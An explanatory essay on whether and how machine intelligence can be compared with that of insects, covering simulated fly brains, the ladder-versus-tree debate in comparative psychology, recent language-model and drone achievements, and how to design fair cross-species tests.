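Suppose researchers eventually measure everything they need and make a perfect copy of a fly's brain, with a simulated body and world to match. Nobody would have to define intelligence to know that the copy was as intelligent as the fly. Similarly, someone who photocopies a poem in a language they can't read gets a poem as good as the original, without knowing what makes it good.

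This works because a perfect copy matches the fly on every task, so it doesn't matter how much weight each task gets. A drone that flew worse than a fly but learned better could rank above or below it, depending on the weights, and a perfect copy wouldn't help anyone choose those weights.

A perfect copy of a fly would therefore have a fly's intelligence, but another machine might be just as intelligent without resembling a fly inside. The copy also provides only one point of comparison, for one species. We still would not know whether a chatbot is more or less intelligent than a fly, or even how a fly compares with a bee.

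The argument also needs the copy to be perfect, at least in everything that counts as intelligence. If a simulation flies well but can't learn, someone has to decide how much the missing ability matters, which is the same weighting problem. All existing simulations have gaps like this. Under definitions that count resources, such as Kurzweil's, even a perfect copy would not match the fly if the computer running it needed far more energy to do the same things.

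A perfect copy also wouldn't show that AI researchers had learned to design something as capable as a fly. They could make the copy by measuring a fly's brain in enough detail, without understanding why it works. The date they managed this would depend largely on progress in microscopy and biology, so it would be a poor guide to when AI systems built in other ways will reach any particular level.

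### Would the copy feel anything?

Functionalists, who think that running the right program is enough for consciousness, would expect a perfect copy to feel whatever the fly feels, if anything. People who tie consciousness to life, as Seth does, would expect the copy to feel nothing even if real flies do feel something, because a simulated fly has no living cells to maintain. The two sides therefore disagree about the copy only if flies are conscious, and nobody knows whether they are.

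Watching the copy would not settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect it to behave exactly as the fly does.

Some people online worried that the virtual flies of 2026 were being tortured. This is easiest to imagine in Wormuth's version of Doom, because it stimulates the kind of dopamine neurons that help real flies learn from punishment. Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. A functionalist could agree about the current ones, since they leave out much of what a fly's neurons do. But functionalists don't agree on how closely a simulation must match a fly before it might suffer, and they will need an answer as simulations improve. Someone who thinks that only living things can feel would say that extra detail makes no difference.

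## Are today's AI systems above or below insects?

Very few AI systems are copies of an insect's brain, and placing the rest above or below insects requires a way to rank very different things. People usually picture a ladder with insects near the bottom, then mice, apes and humans, and perhaps machines above us. "Above" and "below" have a single meaning only if such a ladder exists.

### The ladder and the tree

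Long before the theory of evolution, Aristotle arranged living things on a scale from lower to higher, which later scholars called the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that comparative psychologists were still using it. One of their targets was M. E. Bitterman, who had given learning problems to fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys and classed each result as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike in spatial problems and fishlike in visual ones. According to Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Bitterman described this pattern as what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

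Hodos and Campbell replied that there is no evolutionary scale, because living species are the tips of a branching tree. Rats and goldfish both descend from an animal that was neither, and their lines have been evolving for the same length of time since. The same is true of insects and people, so no line of animals went from insect to mouse to human. Our last common ancestor with bees was probably a small wormlike animal that lived more than 550 million years ago.

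Biologists have rejected the linear scale since Darwin's time, according to *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, but Darwin himself rejected it less firmly when he wrote about minds. He discussed animal minds mainly by their similarity to ours.

The tree only describes ancestry, so it does not show that all animals are equally intelligent. Macphail accepted Hodos and Campbell's criticism but pointed out that a species can reasonably be called more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems, however distantly the two are related. Greenberg, a psychologist who replied to later criticism from Campbell and Hodos, defended a modified ladder made of levels of complexity. Experiments can test whether abilities line up in this way, and some clearly do not. In 1982 Valerie Hollard and Juan Delius tested how quickly pigeons and people recognised rotated shapes, a common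 item in human intelligence tests. People took longer the further a shape was from upright, but pigeons were about equally quick at every angle.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail proposed that no non-human vertebrate is more intelligent than any other, which goes much further than denying that there is a ladder. He made an exception for humans because they have language. He called his proposal a null hypothesis, meaning an assumption to keep until evidence refutes it.

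His main argument was that an animal can fail a test for many reasons besides a lack of intelligence. In one experiment, rats ran down an alley for 256 food pellets. When the reward dropped to 16, they became slower than rats that had always received 16, as if they were disappointed. Goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms did not slow down when they got only 4. Bitterman concluded that fish, unlike rats, don't form expectations. But he later found that goldfish do link one stimulus with another, which is what he thought expectations required. Other researchers found that rats don't always slow down either, for example when the reward changes from strong to weak sugar water.

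Macphail used the term "contextual variables" for things like hunger, eyesight and the type of reward. To show that goldfish lack an ability, researchers would have to vary all of these, which few have done, and find that the fish still failed.

Most of the published responses to Macphail's hypothesis were hostile. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, quote one that called it an "epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Thomas, who had proposed an eight-level scheme for ranking animals' abilities, objected that Macphail wanted consistent reports of failure, which are hard to publish. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of bird studies, concluded that species do differ in intelligence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities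 instead of intelligence as a whole.

The hypothesis is probably too strong, but it is a good warning against reading much into a failed test. It covers only vertebrates, so it leaves open how a bee compares with a mouse. But if it is even roughly right, a machine that matched a goldfish in intelligence would also match a mouse and a monkey, and the next milestone would be a human.

### A modern ladder, tested

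AI researchers still propose ranking intelligence by levels. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Park, 2020) describes three. Level 1 animals, such as earthworms, act on instinct and learn nothing during their lives. Level 2 animals, such as rats and dogs, learn from their own experience. Level 3 individuals also learn from the experience of others, which humans do best because they have language. Each level is supposed to include the skills of the levels below.

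The example animals do not fit the levels they are assigned to. In 1912 Robert Yerkes reported that an earthworm had learned which arm of a T-shaped maze led to a dark shelter and which led to an electric shock. That puts it on level 2. Bumblebees learn from other bees how to open puzzle boxes, so they belong on level 3. Park notes that researchers have found learning by observation in rats, birds and invertebrates, so rats belong on level 3 too.

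Language models create a different problem because they seem to have reached the top level of the ladder without the bottom one. If someone tells a chatbot that a certain berry made three people ill, it will advise the next person against eating it, which looks like level 3. But it has no instincts for moving about or avoiding harm. Park could reply that the chatbot doesn't count, because words have to be connected to senses and actions. That would preserve the ladder but exclude the machines people most want to place on it.

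Park foresaw some of this and wrote that the levels suit behaviours better than whole creatures. A hungry baby's cry is level 1, avoiding something that hurt is level 2, and copying a parent's use of a phone is level 3. This is sensible, but it means we can't assign a bee or a robot to a single level.

Wack (2026) proposes four levels of vertebrate intelligence that differ in how the brain produces and passes on feedback signals: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (such as whales and dolphins). All four levels describe mammals, so the scale doesn't include insects.

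### What language models can do

In late 2026, the best AI systems can do intellectual work far beyond any nonhuman animal. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is correct, after dozens of people compiled it and several independent programs checked it.

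AI models now also do extremely well at unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 99.9% in September 2026 and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a newer version of the model had reached 100% by December.

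The contextual variables Macphail described matter for machines too. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the test setup preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, but at most 62.7% when it could keep only notes it had chosen to write. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved a famous open problem in mathematics but did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol's score tripled after the company turned on two settings that helped the model remember what it had done. A low score may therefore reflect the setup more than the model.

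### What flying and walking machines can do

None of this helps a machine move through a hedge as an insect can. A different branch of engineering works on giving machines the abilities insects depend on, and its progress has been uneven.

In 2021 Antonio Loquercio and colleagues trained a drone in simulation to avoid obstacles. It then flew through real forests at up to 40 kilometres an hour, using only its onboard cameras and computer. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their drone, Swift, had beaten three champion human pilots in races, and in April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. The racing drones were trained for a particular type of course, with gates to aim for. Bumblebees fly more slowly but can cope with more varied surroundings. Sridhar Ravi and colleagues found in 2020 that a bumblebee approaching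 a narrow gap first inspects it from side to side. If the gap is narrower than its wingspan, the bee turns and flies through sideways.

An ordinary drone with satellite navigation can return home from kilometres away at the press of a button. Without satellites the task is much harder, especially for small machines. In 2024 Tom van Dijk and colleagues used a method borrowed from insects on a 56-gram drone, which estimated how far it had flown and corrected its errors with occasional snapshots of its surroundings. It could retrace indoor routes of up to 100 metres, storing each in less than a kilobyte of memory. Dave Goulson and Jane Stout released marked bumblebees at various distances from their nest, and some came back from nearly 10 kilometres away.

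**Foraging.** A bee finds her own food and brings a surplus back to her nest. Some drones can fly back to a charging dock, but people have to provide the dock and the electricity. In the 2000s, researchers in Bristol built a very slow robot that got its electricity by digesting dead flies that people fed it.

**Coping with damage.** In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that could learn to walk again within two minutes of losing the use of a leg. Thousands of gaits had already been found in simulation, and after the damage the robot tried a few of the most promising. A cockroach that loses a leg changes its gait almost at once. Engineers have also kept four-rotor drones in the air after one rotor failed, although the drones then spin continuously. Bumblebees keep flying as their wings fray from foraging.

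**Energy.** People often praise insects for their efficiency, but this depends on what one measures. A hovering bumblebee that weighs a fifth of a gram burns energy at about 0.07 watts. That is roughly 350 watts per kilogram, while a typical small drone needs 150 to 200. Bees are therefore not especially economical flyers. The advantage is in the brain. The human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1,400 grams. If a bee's brain used energy at the same rate per gram, its one milligram would need

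20 / 1,400 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000014 watts

A drone's onboard computer may use 10 watts, about 700,000 times as much as a bee's brain would if its tissue used energy at the same rate as ours. Even if the bee's brain tissue used energy ten times as fast, the computer would still use about 70,000 times as much.

Engineers have also built flying robots the size of insects. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that one weighing less than a gram could hover for about 1,000 seconds, far longer than earlier machines of that kind, although it got its power through a wire.

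### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine animals' perception and movement until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

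Robots have since done several things that should be hard for them according to the paradox. Drones have beaten champion pilots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though the company said it did not always succeed. These successes weaken the strong version of the paradox, which holds that perception and movement are almost out of reach for robots.

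The gap between AI's reasoning and its physical skills remains because reasoning has advanced even faster. AI systems can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but there is still no robot that can clear up after dinner as reliably as an ordinary teenager.

A lack of training data may explain the paradox better than evolution does. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but no comparable record exists of what muscles and fingertips do. If data is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough of it, however long ago the skills evolved. The pattern also looks stronger than it is because people rarely mention the tasks that don't fit it. Some, such as recognising a familiar face, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead, are hard for both.

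### The case for copying insects

Robot makers increasingly use transformers, the neural networks behind language models. The computer scientist James Marshall and the bee researcher Andrew Barron think transformers are the wrong basis for autonomous robots. In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024), they contrast these networks with a honeybee, which can fly without practice and learns to find its way after about twenty minutes of flights around the hive. Transformers need huge amounts of training data, which is expensive to collect for robots, and often more computing power than a robot can carry. They also sometimes produce false information, which is more dangerous when they control a robot.

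Marshall and Barron think bees manage with so little because insect brains have specialised parts, each suited to a regular feature of the world. One part, for example, detects the pattern of polarised light around the sun, which the insect uses as a compass. A transformer, by contrast, consists of the same block repeated many times and has to learn nearly everything from data. Marshall and Barron recommend copying the specialised circuits found in insects.

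Marshall has a financial interest in this conclusion, which the paper declares. He co-founded and holds shares in Opteran, which develops insect-inspired software for robots, and Barron is an unpaid adviser to the company. These ties are a reason to check the comparisons, though they don't make the argument wrong.

Some of these comparisons are uneven. A bee needs little practice because evolution has already shaped its brain, as Marshall and Barron acknowledge when they describe animal brains as "massively 'pre-trained' on a planetary scale". Its twenty minutes of flying should be compared with the brief extra training a robot needs for a new place, not with everything that went into the robot's network. The smallest language model Marshall and Barron mention has 8 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the 80 million in the largest object-detection network they mention. Yet they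 describe language models as ten thousand times the size of object-detection networks.

Their claim that transformers do not reason and lack models of how the world works has held up least well. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan its moves. The games were simple and turn-based, so this does not show that such a model could land on a moving flower, but it is hard to describe what the model did as matching inputs to remembered outputs.

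Engineers have also found ways to work with limited computing power. In 2025 the robot company Figure described a humanoid with two networks on board. A large one interprets the scene and the instructions several times a second, while a much smaller one controls the body 200 times a second. Kaufmann's racing drone used a control network with only two layers of 128 units. This supports Marshall and Barron's view that fast control does not require an enormous model. But the drone's network learned to race by trial and error in simulation, so its success is not evidence for copying insects.

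### Six abilities and three contestants

Marshall and Barron prefer to compare machines by autonomy, which they consider measurable, unlike intelligence. But they do not provide a scale, and autonomy also has many parts. The table gives rough scores to a bumblebee, a leading language model and a good research drone with satellite navigation. Each scores 0 if it can't do the task, 1 if it can in limited conditions, and 2 if it does so reliably.

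| Ability | Bumblebee | Language model | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying through clutter | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Getting home from a kilometre away | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Keeping itself supplied with energy | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Carrying on with a damaged body | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Solving an unfamiliar puzzle | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Proving a theorem | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Without deciding how much each ability matters, we can rank one system above another only if it does at least as well on every row and better on at least one. The bumblebee ranks above the drone by this rule, but the language model can't be ranked against either, because it does better on puzzles and theorems and worse on everything else.

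Weighting the rows gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights, and no experiment could show which weights are right. If every row counts equally, the bee gets 9, the drone 5 and the language model 4. If puzzles and theorems each count *x* times as much as the other rows, the bee's total is 8 + *x*, the drone's is 5, and the language model's is 4*x*. The language model then overtakes the drone when *x* is above 1.25 and the bee when *x* is above about 2.7. Someone who thinks reasoning is three times as important as flying will therefore rank the language model first, while someone who thinks it is twice as important will rank the bee first.

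Even the bee's ranking above the drone depends on which abilities we list. Suppose we add the ability to fly to a place that someone else has described. A drone does this when a person types in coordinates. Honeybees do it too, by following a nestmate's dance, but bumblebees have no dance that gives directions. If we include this row, we can't rank any of the three above another.

Connecting the language model to the drone also leaves the ranking unclear. If the combined system matched the better of the two on every row, it would beat the bee at puzzles and theorems but still lose at flying through clutter, finding energy and coping with damage.

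This happens whenever the systems being compared differ a lot. If each of the six rows were a coin toss between two systems, one or the other would win all six only once in 32 times. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, unlike separate coin tosses, so two students are easier to rank than a student and a bee. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises researchers who assume that species across the whole tree of life have a similar general intelligence to different degrees.

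### Are insect abilities a step towards general AI?

Brooks saw insect-level intelligence as a step toward human intelligence because sensing and moving took evolution much longer than reasoning did. But insects are a strange choice even on evolutionary grounds, since flight, compound eyes and the bee's compass evolved in their own branch and none of our ancestors had them. A better guide would be the order in which abilities appeared among our ancestors. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* proposes such an order, with thirteen hypotheses covering some 600 million years. Engineers could try building abilities in that order without ranking any living animal.

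Machines don't have to follow such a sequence, since language models learned to write and prove theorems without first learning to walk. A supporter of Brooks can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, whose knowledge of falling, lifting and getting lost is in that text. That may well be true, and it would mean that people had to go through the earlier stages before models could skip them.

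Insect abilities do not seem to be sufficient either. Drones have become excellent flyers without showing any sign of reasoning about anything else.

How much this matters depends on what people mean by general AI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Taken literally, that includes carpentry and nursing, so a general AI would have to control a body well in messy surroundings. Studying insects might help engineers build such a system. But if general AI only has to do what people can do at a desk, it may never need to match a fly at anything flies do well.

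### Giving animals and machines the same test

The scores in the table above are judgements, and a shared test would be better. Intelligence tests designed for people are not suitable. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests, though nobody would call it intelligent.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, argue that a test for all kinds of creatures and machines should keep the task the same and change only the interface, meaning how the subject receives information and gives answers. A deaf person can take a test in writing, and a blind person can take the same test aloud. A bee could learn that a blue card means "left", while a program receives a number with the same meaning. A fair interface must not give away part of the answer or hide part of the question.

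An early trial shows how hard it is to choose the task. Researchers gave people and some simple learning programs the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people did not clearly win. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the test could be given to both groups but did not measure intelligence properly. They may be right, because the exercises were very simple. But researchers who reject every test that people do not win can only confirm their existing belief that people are more intelligent.

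The Animal-AI project tests programs in a virtual arena, using tasks taken from research on animals. A program has to get food by going round barriers, remembering where something disappeared or choosing the larger portion. In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave the same tasks to children aged six to ten. The best programs did about as well as the children at simple navigation but worse at tasks such as detours and keeping track of hidden objects. In 2024, another team tested the language models of the time, which also did worse than the children, though much stronger models have appeared since.

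No insect has taken these tests, but one could. Researchers already study flies that walk on a floating ball or beat their wings in front of a screen that changes as they turn. To give flies these tests, researchers would have to replace the arena's colours and shapes with ones a fly notices, and find a reward it wants.

### What a comparison has to state

"Human-level" claims have the same weaknesses as claims about insects. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses a program that played the video game Breakout at a supposedly human level. A slight change in screen brightness, which people would barely notice, ruined its play. George would reserve the term "human-level" for tests that require a system to learn from few examples, cope with conditions unlike its training and take on new tasks.

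A narrower claim comparing a machine with an insect can still be useful, but it has to include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The table gives an example comparing a drone with a bumblebee.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Species | Worker buff-tailed bumblebees, 30 from each of three nests |
| Task | Return to the nest, or to the launch pad, from a release point one kilometre away |
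| Conditions | Daylight, light wind, open farmland, no satellite navigation |
| Learning history | A week of flights in the area for both, none from the release point; a full account of the drone's earlier training |
| Resources | Weight, flying time and energy use, including any computing done elsewhere |
| Pass mark | The drone returns within two hours at least as often as the bees do |

Each line prevents a common mistake. If the makers did not name the species, they could compare the drone with whichever insect was easiest to beat. If they allowed satellite navigation, the drone would pass easily, but the test would no longer show that it could find its way by sight. If they ignored computing done elsewhere, a tiny drone could get its directions from a data centre and still seem as efficient as a bee.

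Before the test, the makers should also choose the pass mark and decide how to count bees that don't return because they die, get lost or stop to feed. If half the bees came back and 60% of the drone's flights succeeded, the drone would pass. Its makers could then say it was at least as good as these bumblebees at getting home from a kilometre away in fine weather. They would need a different test to claim anything about foraging.
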